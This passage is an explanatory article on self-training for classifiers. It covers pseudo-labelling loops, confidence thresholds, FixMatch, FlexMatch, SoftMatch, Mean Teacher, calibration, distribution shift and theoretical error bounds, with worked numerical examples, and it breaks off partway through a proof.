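# Self-training: how a classifier learns from its own labels, where it is used, and why it fails when data keep changing

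## What is self-training, and where did it come from?

Self-training is a machine-learning method for improving a classifier with unlabelled data. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and wanted mail. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. Hand labelling is slow and expensive, while unlabelled data are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. In self-training, a classifier trains on the human-labelled examples, assigns labels to the unlabelled ones, and then trains again on both. The labels it assigns are called pseudo-labels, and training treats them as true although no person has checked them. Because the method combines labelled and unlabelled data, researchers class it as a form of semi-supervised learning.

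### The loop

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, set out the standard procedure, which runs as follows.

1. Train a classifier on the human-labelled examples.
2. Run it on the unlabelled examples and record its predictions.
3. Select the predictions that pass some test, usually a minimum level of confidence, and move those examples into the training set with their predicted labels.
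4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no unlabelled examples remain or none of them passes the test.

In step 4, training minimises the average error on the human-labelled examples plus the average error on the pseudo-labelled ones, with a weight on the second term that the designer chooses.

The plain version of the loop depends on step 3. Amini and colleagues point out that if the classifier labelled everything in the first round, the retrained classifier would perform exactly like the one it replaced. The new labels would all match the old classifier's predictions, so retraining would have nothing to correct. Designers who keep every label have to change something else between rounds, such as the size of the model or the amount of noise in its inputs.

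For example, suppose a spam filter starts with 100 labelled messages, half of them spam, and 10,000 unlabelled ones. From the labelled messages it learns a few cues, such as that "lottery" and "prize" suggest spam and "minutes attached" suggests wanted mail. It then computes the probability that each unlabelled message is spam. The designer has set it to keep a prediction only when the probability of either spam or wanted mail is at least 95%. In the first round, 1,500 messages meet this threshold, 600 as spam and 900 as wanted mail. The filter adds them to the training set with their predicted labels, which brings the set to 1,600 messages and leaves 8,500 unlabelled.

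Many of the 600 new spam messages mention a lottery and also contain the phrase "crypto wallet", which appeared nowhere in the original 100. After retraining, the filter also treats "crypto wallet" as a cue. Messages that mention a wallet but no lottery rise from 60% in round one to 97% in round two, which passes the threshold. The filter can now catch a kind of spam that no person labelled. In total, 3,000 more messages pass in round two, which brings the training set to 4,600 and leaves 5,500 unlabelled.

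Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose 20 of the 600 "spam" messages were really newsletters from a school with a raffle, which the filter mislabeled because they contained the word "prize". In round two the filter learns to treat the school's name as a sign of spam, and it starts to reject notices about term dates that it had classified correctly before. None of the human-labeled messages mention the school, so nothing in the loop corrects the error. Ruder (2018), in *An overview of proxy-label approaches for semi-supervised learning*, considers the main drawback of self-training to be that the model cannot correct its own mistakes and amplifies the ones it makes with confidence.

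### Confidence, entropy and the two kinds of label

Modern classifiers output a probability for every class, and the probabilities add up to one. For one message, the filter might output 0.97 for spam and 0.03 for wanted mail. Its confidence is the larger number, 0.97. *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* (2025) describes this as the typical way to estimate how far to trust a pseudo-label. Confidence can differ from accuracy. If a filter labels 1,000 messages with a confidence of 0.97, about 970 of those labels should be right. If only 850 are, the filter is overconfident, and a 95% confidence threshold lets in far more errors than the designer expected.

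Entropy measures how spread out the whole set of probabilities is. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With logarithms to base 2, the prediction above has an entropy of about 0.19. A prediction of 0.6 against 0.4 has an entropy of about 0.97, an even split has exactly 1, and a prediction with all the probability on one class has 0. With two classes, higher confidence always means lower entropy. With more classes, a more confident prediction can have higher entropy, because entropy also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Some methods, discussed later, skip explicit labels and train the model directly to lower entropy.

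A pseudo-label can be hard or soft. A hard label keeps only the most probable class, so the message above becomes "spam", or (1, 0). A soft label keeps all the probabilities, (0.97, 0.03). Hard labels discard the model's uncertainty, so messages with spam probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 get the same label. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, report that most of the methods they cover still use hard labels, because these push the model towards low-entropy (more confident) predictions.

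The model that assigns the pseudo-labels is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. In the spam example, the round-one filter is the teacher of the round-two filter, which then becomes the teacher of the next. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) notes that the current model can also generate the labels, in which case a single network labels some data, trains on them, and labels some more. Both arrangements start with a source model, which is the classifier after training on human labels and before any self-training.

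### When the data change

The loop in the survey by Amini and colleagues assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of inputs with the same correct answers. Deployed models often receive data that differ from their training data, a difference called distribution shift. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts these shifts by which part of the relation between an input x and its class y has changed.

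Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(y|x), stays the same. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a driving system trained in clear weather and then used in fog and snow. Under label shift, the class proportions, P(y), change, but each class looks the same as before. A diagnostic model might be trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and then used in a region where the disease is common. Under concept shift, P(x) stays the same but the right answer for a given input changes. For example, a reader who used to want a shop's weekly offers now regards the same messages as spam. Maharana and colleagues also list conditional shift, in which the make-up of a class changes, as when "car" meant mostly sedans in training and means trucks afterwards.

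Covariate shift and label shift normally change the mix of inputs, so unlabelled data contain at least some evidence of them. Pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so no number of unlabelled messages can reveal it, and a filter that trains on its own labels will keep reinforcing the old answer.

### Neighbouring methods

Several other techniques use unlabelled data or model-made labels and are easy to confuse with self-training. *M56*, a set of course notes from Dalhousie University, defines self-supervised learning as building a practice task from the raw data, such as predicting a hidden part of the input, so that the model learns useful features before it sees any class labels. Distillation usually has a large, fully trained teacher label data for a smaller, faster student. Its aim is a model that takes less computation to run, while self-training aims to improve the model. Active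 learning picks out unlabelled examples, typically the ones the model is least sure about, and sends them to a person to label. For that reason, *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark on photographs of the sky, treats active learning and pseudo-labelling as separate strategies.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Kage and colleagues extend "pseudo-label" to cover distillation and parts of self-supervised learning, because in all of them a network's output replaces a human label.

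### From 1965 to deep networks

Engineers had the idea of self-training before most of the field's present vocabulary existed. In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) analysed a machine for detecting an unknown pattern that appears at random in a noisy signal. Scudder proved that when a teacher supplies the right answers, the machine converges, with probability one, to the best possible detector, a filter matched to the pattern. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output and worked out the long-run error rate. This untaught machine does not converge to the matched filter, but in any practical case it performs almost as well. The analysis assumes that the pattern stays fixed, which matters a good deal when the data change. Machines of this sort were called "decision-directed", a term Amini and colleagues still give as a synonym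 for self-training.

Self-training became famous through a 1995 paper in language processing, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*. The paper addresses how to decide which meaning a word has in a given sentence, such as whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. Marti Hearst had tried something similar in 1991, adding a classifier's most confident labels to its hand-labelled training set, but had described the procedure in only two sentences. Yarowsky wanted to avoid using hand-labelled sentences at all. He took all 7,538 uses of "plant" from a corpus of 460 million words and chose one seed word for each meaning, "life" and "manufacturing". He labelled the 82 uses near "life" as living things and the 106 near "manufacturing" as factories, which left 98% unlabelled.

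The algorithm then trained a simple classifier, a ranked list of neighbouring words that indicated each meaning, on those 188 cases. The classifier picked up further cues, such as "animal" and "equipment", and labelled every case it could above a probability threshold. The cycle repeated until the number of unlabelled cases stopped falling. By the end, "plant growth" and a nearby "car" had replaced the seed words at the top of the list. The algorithm also used the fact that a word almost always keeps one meaning within a document. In 37,232 hand-labelled examples, a word that occurred more than once in a document had its majority meaning there 99.8% of the time. The algorithm could therefore use several confident labels in a document to fill in a missing label or correct a doubtful one.

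Yarowsky's algorithm could also withdraw labels, which the standard loop does not do. An example stayed in the training set only while the probability of its label stayed above the threshold. If new evidence lowered that probability too far, the example went back to the unlabelled pool. Yarowsky found that this corrected most early mistakes, though some strong cues could still become fixed to the wrong class. To correct these, he occasionally widened the window of neighbouring words and randomly varied the threshold.

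Over twelve words with two meanings each, the method averaged 96.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled examples reached 96.1%, and always guessing the more common meaning gave 63.9%. The comparison slightly favours self-training, because the supervised classifier did not use the one-meaning-per-document rule. Without that rule, the best self-trained version scored 95.5%, and it needed a person to spend a couple of minutes per word sorting a list of cues. Results also depended on the seeds: with only two seed words, accuracy on "sake" (benefit or drink) fell to 59.6%, below the 82.8% from always guessing the more common meaning. Seeds from a dictionary definition raised it to 95.8%. Matching a supervised system with almost no human labelling was still a striking result, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave Yarowsky's paper its 25-year test-of-time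 award.

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, introduced co-training, in which two classifiers label data for each other. The method needs data with two "views", each sufficient in principle to determine the class. For a web page, one view is the words on the page and the other is the words in links to it from other pages. Co-training trains one classifier on each view and adds the examples each classifier labels most confidently to a training set they share.

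The two classifiers are useful to each other because they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the link classifier wrongly takes a page for a course home page because of an odd phrase in a link. If link wording and page wording are unrelated once the class is given, that error is random for the page classifier, and random errors average out over enough examples. When a single classifier trains on its own output, its errors come from the features it relies on, like the school's name in the spam filter. Blum and Mitchell proved that if the two views are independent given the class, and an algorithm can learn the classes despite random label errors, then a weak initial classifier and unlabelled data are enough to reach any desired accuracy. They doubted that real web pages meet the independence condition.

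Their experiment was small. They had 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments, 22% of them course home pages, and set a quarter aside for testing. Training began with 12 labelled pages, three course pages and nine others. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier added the one page it most confidently labelled a course page and the three it most confidently labelled as something else. Averaged over five random splits of the data, the results were:

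| Classifier | Error, 12 labelled pages only | Error after co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Words in links to the page | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

The combined error more than halved, but nearly all of the gain was in the page classifier. Blum and Mitchell suggested that links contain too few words to support a much better link classifier, and they called for more tests because they had tried only one task on one dataset. Yarowsky's method also fits their scheme, with the document as one view of a word and its neighbouring words as the other.

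These early systems were simple models of word patterns. Self-training came back with deep neural networks in *Pseudo-Label*, where Lee (2013) trained a network to read handwritten digits. For each unlabelled image, Lee used the network's most probable class as the label. Much larger systems for images and speech followed.

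## How are pseudo-labels chosen and used in training?

The designer of a self-training system must decide which of the model's predictions to keep as labels and how much weight to give them relative to human labels. Both decisions affect the loss, the number that training is meant to minimize.

### The training loss

Amini and colleagues write the loss in a general form that covers most versions of the method:

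L = (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(x), y) + (γ/u) Σ ℓ(h(x′), ỹ) + λ‖h‖²

The first term is the average loss over the m human-labelled examples, where x is an input, y is its label and h(x) is the model's prediction. The second term is the average loss over the u pseudo-labelled examples, where ỹ is the label the model assigned to the input x′. The third term grows with the size of the model's weights and is there to keep the model from memorising its training set.

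The function ℓ measures how far a prediction is from a label. It is usually the cross-entropy, which for a hard label equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled class. The loss is 0.03 when that probability is 0.97, 0.51 when it is 0.60, and 3.91 when it is 0.02.

The number γ sets how much the pseudo-labels influence training. When γ = 0, the classifier trains only on human labels. Each sum is an average, so a label's weight also depends on the size of its group. In the spam example above, the filter had 100 human labels and 1,500 pseudo-labels after the first round. With γ = 1, the two groups have equal total influence, so each human label counts fifteen times as much as each pseudo-label.

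### Lee's rising weight

Lee kept every pseudo-label, however unsure the network was, and controlled only their weight in training. The network relabelled its unlabelled images at every update, so the method has no separate rounds. The weight was zero for the first 100 passes through the data, so the network learned from human labels alone. It then rose linearly to 3 at pass 600 and stayed there. Lee warned that too high a weight disturbs training even on the labelled data, and too low a weight wastes the unlabelled data.

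On handwritten digits with 100 human labels, adding unlabelled images reduced the error from 21.89% to 16.15%. With 600 labels it fell from 8.57% to 5.03%, and with 3,000 from 3.72% to 2.80%. Lee tuned the settings on a separate set of 1,000 labelled images, so the 100-label result relied on 1,100 labelled images in total.

### Pseudo-labels as entropy minimisation

Lee explained the gain with an idea that Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, had put forward in 2004. They began from a negative result. If a model describes only the probability of each class given an input, then unlabelled inputs do not change how well the model fits the data, and it can learn nothing from them. To gain anything, the designer has to assume some relation between the inputs and the classes. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes overlap little, so that a good classifier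 should be sure about most inputs. They turned this assumption into a loss:

L = −Σ log p(y|x) + λ Σ H(p(x′))

The first sum is the cross-entropy on the labelled examples. The second adds up the entropy H of the model's predictions on the unlabelled examples, so training favours models that make confident predictions on them.

Training on hard pseudo-labels has nearly the same effect as entropy minimisation. For a two-class prediction of (0.60, 0.40), the hard label is (1, 0). The cross-entropy against that label is 0.51, and the entropy of the prediction is 0.67, using natural logarithms. The hard-label loss never exceeds the entropy, and both reach zero only when all the probability is on one class. The two methods differ in how they reach that minimum, although Lee called them equivalent. When the split is almost even, entropy minimisation barely moves the model, while a hard label pushes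 it firmly towards the class that is slightly ahead.

In Lee's test of a network trained with 600 labelled digits, adding pseudo-labels cut the average entropy of its predictions from 0.035 to 0.007 on the unlabelled images and from 0.032 to 0.011 on unseen test images.

Grandvalet and Bengio showed that self-training corresponds to their loss with λ = 1. They recommended using smaller weights and raising the weight slowly, and Lee adopted this schedule. Their main experiment used artificial data with two classes in 75 different set-ups. A simple classifier that ignored the unlabelled data averaged 14.9% error. Entropy minimisation reduced this to 14.1%, and the same classifier with every label known reached 10.4%. They also tested data in which the boundary between the classes ran through the middle of each cluster, so that the assumption was false. Tuning on the labelled examples then set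 λ close to zero, and the method did about as well as training on the labels alone. Tent, a later method for deployed models, minimises entropy without any labelled examples, so it lacks this safeguard.

### FixMatch

With only a confidence threshold, a model learns little from its own labels because its predictions already agree with them. If it gives a class a probability of 0.97 and then trains on that class as the label, the loss is only about 0.03. To solve this, *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines the threshold with consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer for an input and for altered copies of it.

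1. Make a lightly altered copy by shifting the image up to 12.5% and flipping it left to right half the time.
2. Run the model on this copy. If its highest class probability is at least 0.95, keep that class as a hard label. Otherwise ignore the image in this update.
3. Make a heavily altered copy with random distortions, such as rotation and changes of colour and contrast, and blank out part of it.
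4. Run the model on the heavily altered copy and compute the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label from step 2.

Each update uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images. The loss on the unlabelled images is

ℓᵤ = (1/n) Σ 1[max(q) ≥ 0.95] · CE(q̂, p)

Here q is the prediction on the lightly altered copy, q̂ is its hard label, p is the prediction on the heavily altered copy, and CE is the cross-entropy. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training adds this loss to the loss on the labelled images.

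Suppose a batch has three unlabelled images, and the model's predictions on their lightly altered copies are (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). Only the first passes the threshold, and its label becomes class one. If the model gives class one a probability of 0.55 on the heavily altered copy of that image, the loss for the image is 0.60. The other two images contribute nothing, so the average loss over the batch is 0.20. If the designer had kept all three labels, as Lee did, and trained on the copies that produced them, the losses would have been 0.03, 0.51 and 0.92, so the prediction the model was least sure about would have had the most influence.

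Sohn and colleagues divide the loss on pseudo-labels by the number of unlabelled images in the batch, including the ignored ones. Few predictions reach the 0.95 threshold early in training, so the pseudo-labels start with little influence and gain more as the model becomes confident. The researchers found that this made a rising weight like Lee's unnecessary.

FixMatch had an error of 5.07% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, when it used only 250 of the labels. Pseudo-labelling that trained on the same copy it had labelled had an error of 49.78%, worse than the roughly 40% from training on heavily altered copies of the 250 labelled images alone. When FixMatch trained on lightly altered copies instead of heavily altered ones, its accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to guessing. When it made its labels from heavily altered copies, training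 broke down early.

FixMatch's accuracy also depends on which images people label. With one labelled image per class, it ranged from 49% to 85%. When people labelled the most typical image of each class, the median was 78%, and when they labelled outliers, the model did no better than chance.

### Quantity against quality

A strict threshold gives cleaner labels but fewer of them. Suppose a strict threshold keeps 4,000 labels, 120 of them wrong, and a loose one keeps 8,000, 960 of them wrong. The error rate rises from 3% to 12%, and among the 4,000 extra labels it is 21% (840 wrong). The other 3,160 extra labels are correct, and the model may learn more from them because it was less confident about them.

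Sohn and colleagues measured this trade-off by training FixMatch with eight thresholds on one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels. Results for five of the thresholds appear here, and the figures for kept and wrong labels are from the end of training.

| Threshold | Test error | Unlabelled images kept | Kept labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.40% | 100% | 6.39% |
| 0.75 | 5.09% | 99.82% | 5.35% |
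| 0.90 | 4.90% | 99.21% | 3.85% |
| 0.95 | 4.84% | 98.13% | 3.47% |
| 0.99 | 5.05% | 92.14% | 2.06% |

Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The table supports this for very low thresholds, but the differences in error between thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99 are too small to rank them, since the error varied by about 0.3 points from one set of 250 labels to another. The threshold has most of its effect early in training, because by the end the model is confident about almost everything.

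A high threshold can exclude many correct pseudo-labels. In *SoftMatch*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) gave a classifier four labelled points from a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. A fixed high threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels.

### Other ways to choose and weight labels

The simplest alternative to a fixed threshold is to label a set share of the examples, choosing those with the most confident predictions. Amini and colleagues describe a method that raises the share each round until it reaches half. Another version takes the top 20%, then the top 40%, and so on. This guarantees a supply of labels even when no prediction reaches 0.95. However, it adds the full share even when the labels are poor, and the most confident examples may all come from the easy classes.

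A single threshold for all classes has the same problem with easy classes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, found that pseudo-labels come out unevenly spread across classes even when the labelled and unlabelled data are both balanced. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, therefore gave each class its own moving threshold. FlexMatch counts the unlabelled images that the model assigns to each class with a confidence above 0.95, and divides each count by the largest one. If β is the result for a class, the threshold for that class is

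T = 0.95 × β / (2 − β)

Suppose the model confidently labels 4,000 images as ships, 3,200 as cats and 400 as birds, and ships are the largest class. The thresholds are 0.95 for ships, 0.63 for cats and 0.05 for birds. With ten classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.10, so every image the model calls a bird gets a label, however unsure the model is. At the start of training, when most images have not passed 0.95, FlexMatch divides by the number of unused images instead of the largest class's count, so all the thresholds start near zero and rise gradually.

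Zhang and colleagues tested FlexMatch on CIFAR-100 with four labels for each of the 100 classes. Its error was 39.94%, compared with 46.42% for FixMatch, and it passed FixMatch's final accuracy after about a twentieth of the training. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, FlexMatch had a higher error than FixMatch with 40 labels (8.19% against 3.81%). FlexMatch assumes that classes are about equally common, which is not true of SVHN. Zhang and colleagues think that the rarer digits never reach a high count, so their thresholds stay low and keep letting in wrong labels. Chen, Tao and colleagues blame the large number of wrong labels that FlexMatch admits at the start.

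SoftMatch, the method that Chen, Tao and colleagues proposed, gives less confident labels a smaller weight where a threshold would discard them. It keeps a running average μ and variance σ² of the model's confidence on unlabelled data. A prediction with confidence c at or above μ gets the full weight of 1, and one below it gets

w = exp(−(c − μ)² / 2σ²)

If μ is 0.80 and σ is 0.20, the three predictions from the FixMatch example get weights of 1, 0.61 and 0.14. As the model improves, μ rises and σ shrinks, so the weighting becomes stricter. To balance the classes, SoftMatch also raises the weights of classes that the model rarely predicts. It leaves the labels unchanged, because adjusting them would create more wrong ones.

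### Separating the teacher from the student

In FixMatch, FlexMatch and SoftMatch a single network makes the labels and learns from them. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, argued that a network in this position can settle into its own mistakes, a hazard known as confirmation bias that a later section covers. Their method, Mean Teacher, uses two copies of the network. The student learns in the usual way. The teacher's weights θ′ are a running average of the student's weights θ, and the method updates them after every training step t:

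θ′ₜ = α θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θₜ

Tarvainen and Valpola set α to 0.99 early in training, so that the teacher quickly drops the student's poor early weights, then raised it to 0.999, which makes the teacher an average of the student's weights over roughly the last thousand steps. The student trains to match the teacher's full set of probabilities on the same image with different random noise, so the method uses soft labels and no threshold.

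On SVHN with 250 labels, training on the labels alone gave 27.77% error. Using the network as its own teacher reduced this to 9.69%, and Mean Teacher reduced it to 4.35%. The two teacher methods did equally well when every label was available, so the benefit of Mean Teacher's averaging appears when labels are scarce.

With even fewer labels, Mean Teacher falls far behind FixMatch. The table gives test errors from a comparison by Chen, Tao and colleagues, who used four labelled images per class and averaged over three runs. STL-10 is a set of photographs in which some unlabelled images show kinds of object that are missing from the labelled ones.

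| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling with a threshold | 74.61% | 87.45% | 64.61% | 74.68% |
| Mean Teacher | 70.09% | 81.11% | 36.09% | 71.72% |
| FixMatch | 7.47% | 46.42% | 3.81% | 35.97% |
| FlexMatch | 4.97% | 39.94% | 8.19% | 29.15% |
| SoftMatch | 4.91% | 37.10% | 2.33% | 21.42% |

The largest gains came from training on heavily altered copies, which the first two methods do not do. The choice between a threshold and a weight matters less, especially when there are more labels. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch, FlexMatch and SoftMatch all had error rates between 4.0% and 4.3%.

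An averaged teacher still follows its student, so errors the student learns eventually reach the teacher. Noisy Student, described in a later section, freezes the teacher for a whole round. In *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) separated the teacher and student roles within one network. They had found that FixMatch helps the classes a model already handles well and harms the others. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, it raised the accuracy of some classes from 60% to 80% and lowered that of others from 15% to zero.

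Chen, Jiang and colleagues use a network with a shared body that extracts features from the image and two output layers, or heads. One head learns only from human labels and makes the pseudo-labels. The other learns only from the pseudo-labels and is discarded after training. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore cannot directly alter the head that produces them. They can still affect the shared features, so the method also searches for the worst head that training might produce, one that is right on the labelled images and wrong on as many unlabelled ones as possible, and adjusts the features until even that head does well. They report an average improvement of 18.9% over FixMatch across 13 tasks. *Dual Classification Head Self-training Network for Cross-scene Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) applies a two-head design to images that record many wavelengths of light, training on one scene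 and classifying another.

### Calibration

As with the spam filter, an overconfident model accepts more wrong labels than its threshold implies. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measures the mismatch with the expected calibration error. Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin has 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 85%, and the other has 400 with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65%. The gaps are 0.12 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.092.

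Guo and colleagues found that a small 1990s-style network was well calibrated on CIFAR-100, while a much deeper modern one was far more confident than accurate. This is partly because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce the cross-entropy loss further only by becoming more confident. Self-training pushes confidence still higher because each kept pseudo-label sets a target probability of 1, whether or not the label is right.

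FixMatch was somewhat overconfident even though it worked well. At a threshold of 0.99, a calibrated model would mislabel at most 1% of the examples it kept, but FixMatch mislabeled 2.06%. In practice, designers tune the threshold. Sohn and colleagues used 0.95 on the small-image datasets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used 0.7 with 10% of the labels and 0.9 with 1%.

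Calibration can be corrected after training, and Guo and colleagues found that the simplest method, temperature scaling, often worked best. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. Choosing that number requires labelled examples that the model has not trained on and that come from the same distribution as the data it will classify. In self-training, there are usually few labels to spare for this, and when the data drift, the old labelled examples no longer match the new inputs. A fixed-share rule avoids part of the problem because it only needs the predictions to be ranked correctly by confidence, but it gives no estimate of how many of the chosen labels are wrong.

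Calibration also depends on the choice of network. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the most recent image classifiers, especially those without convolutions (filters that slide across the image), were among the best calibrated. Their calibration also worsened less under distribution shift than that of earlier networks.

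## Why can a model learn anything from its own labels?

A model that trains on its own predictions gets no new labels from outside. Its accuracy can still rise, but only if something in the training keeps the student (the model being trained) from copying the teacher (the model that produced the labels), and if the distribution of the unlabelled inputs carries information about their classes.

### When retraining changes nothing

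Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved two small results in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that show how easily a student ends up the same as its teacher. One concerns soft labels. Suppose the teacher gives a message a spam probability of 0.8, and the student trains on the soft label (0.8, 0.2). The student's cross-entropy loss is 0.500 if it also predicts 0.8, 0.526 if it predicts 0.7, and 0.545 if it predicts 0.9. Matching the teacher gives the lowest possible loss on every input, so the old model is already optimal, however many unlabelled examples there are.

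The other result is that a linear classifier trained on its own hard labels can minimise its loss without changing any predictions. The classifier computes a score for each input, and the sign of the score decides the class. The training loss falls as scores move further from zero on the labelled side. Multiplying all the weights by a large number therefore brings the loss to its lowest possible level without changing any sign. Training might also reach a different model with an equally low loss, but nothing in the loss favours it. Regularisation, such as the penalty on large weights in the general loss given earlier, prevents this rescaling, so the student has to lower its loss by moving the boundary. The heavily altered copies in FixMatch also give the student something to learn.

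*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) reports the same standstill in linear regression, where the model predicts a number. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model, the student, learns from fresh inputs that the previous model, its teacher, has labelled. If a student sees at least as many examples as it has weights, it recovers its teacher's weights exactly, and further rounds change nothing. With fewer examples, it recovers only the part of its teacher's weights that the examples cover, and loses some noise and some signal.

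Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on the inputs. Wu and colleagues analyzed a case where the inputs vary most along one direction and the right answer depends on that direction. Suppose the model has twice as many weights as examples, the inputs have a variance of 25 along the main direction and 1 along all others, the label noise has a variance of 1, and the true weight vector has length 1. Their formulas then give an expected squared error of 1.07 for the first model. The error falls to 0.69 after one round of self-training and 0.62 after two, then rises to 0.71 after three and 0.91 after four. Each round roughly halves the leftover noise and removes about 4% of the signal, so the early rounds help and the later ones hurt. If the inputs varied equally in every direction, signal and noise would shrink at the same rate and the error would not dip.

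### Groups with gaps between them

The usual assumption for classifiers, called the cluster assumption, is that each class forms one or more dense groups of inputs, with sparse regions between the groups of different classes. One formal version keeps only the regions where inputs are denser than a chosen level and requires each connected piece to have a single best label. A good boundary should therefore run through sparse regions.

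A small example shows how a student can use this. Suppose each message has a single score. Wanted mail and spam are equally common, and their scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −2 for wanted mail and +2 for spam. The best threshold is 0, which misclassifies 2.3% of messages. A teacher trained on a few labels sets its threshold at 1, so it misses about one spam message in six and misclassifies 8.0% of all messages. The student calculates the average score of each pseudo-labelled group, 2.29 and −1.66, and sets its own threshold halfway between them, at 0.31. The error falls to 2.8%. Another round moves the threshold to 0.07 and reduces the error to 2.3%.

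The student's rule sets the threshold from the group averages, so the student cannot keep the teacher's threshold. The mislabelled spam messages are too few to pull those averages far from the true centres.

Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*. Their data have d dimensions and form two equally common groups, each symmetric around its centre and less dense farther from it. The student is a linear classifier that trains on hard labels. The algorithm rescales the student's weights to length 1 after every step, so training cannot lower the loss just by making the weights larger. If the first model's error is below a fixed constant, roughly d/ε² unlabelled examples bring the student's error to within ε of the best possible. When the groups are far enough apart, the number of human labels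 needed to train that first model grows only in proportion to d. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many unlabelled examples but no extra human labels.

For Gaussian groups and the logistic loss, the constant in the theorem is less than 0.1%, so the guarantee covers only groups that hardly overlap. The one-dimensional example uses a simpler training rule, but it recovered from an error of 8%, which suggests that self-training works far outside the range of the proof.

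*When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The prompt contains both labelled and unlabelled examples, and a transformer with enough layers can use the unlabelled ones without any change to its weights.

### Expansion

Real classes, such as photographs of dogs, are not bell curves. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, replaced the bell curves with a condition on how well connected each class is. They call two inputs neighbours if an altered copy of one, such as a shifted or recoloured version, lies very close to an altered copy of the other. For a set of inputs V, let N(V) be the set together with all its neighbours. Class i satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V that makes up at most a share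 a of the class obeys

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}

where Pᵢ is the share of class i that a set contains. With c = 6, for example, any 2% of dog photographs must have a neighbourhood that covers at least 12% of dog photographs. The condition rules out isolated islands. If 2% of dog photographs resembled no others, a teacher could mislabel all of them and no correctly labelled neighbour would contradict it.

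A second quantity, the separation error μ, measures how well the classes are separated. It is the share of inputs that have a nearby altered copy in a different class.

Wei and colleagues then analysed a student G that minimises

(c+1)/(c−1) · D(G, T) + 2c/(c−1) · R(G) − Err(T)

D(G, T) is the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher T. R(G) is the share on which the student changes its answer somewhere among the nearby altered copies. Err(T) is the teacher's error, a fixed number that does not affect which student is best. The student therefore has to fit the pseudo-labels and give consistent answers, much as in FixMatch. Their Theorem 4.3 states that the best such student satisfies

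Err(G) ≤ 2/(c−1) · Err(T) + 2c/(c−1) · μ

The proof works by counting neighbours. Suppose the teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 images, c = 6, and the student is perfectly consistent. For simplicity, suppose also that the student disagrees with the teacher on 100 images, as it would if it got every answer right.

1. Suppose 30 of the teacher's mistakes survive in the student. By expansion, those 30 and their neighbours number at least 180 images.
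2. The teacher mislabelled only 100 images in total, so it labelled at least 80 of the 180 correctly.
3. A consistent student gives those 80 the same wrong answers as their neighbours, so it disagrees with the teacher on all 80.
4. It also disagrees with the teacher on the 70 mistakes it corrected, which makes 150 disagreements. That exceeds 100, so 30 mistakes cannot survive.

If n mistakes survive, there is a contradiction whenever 6n − 100 > n, which means n > 20. So at most 20 of the teacher's mistakes can survive. If 20 do, 80 of the student's 100 disagreements with the teacher are corrections, and at most 20 can be new errors. The total is then at most 40 errors in 1,000, or 4%, which is the first term of the bound.

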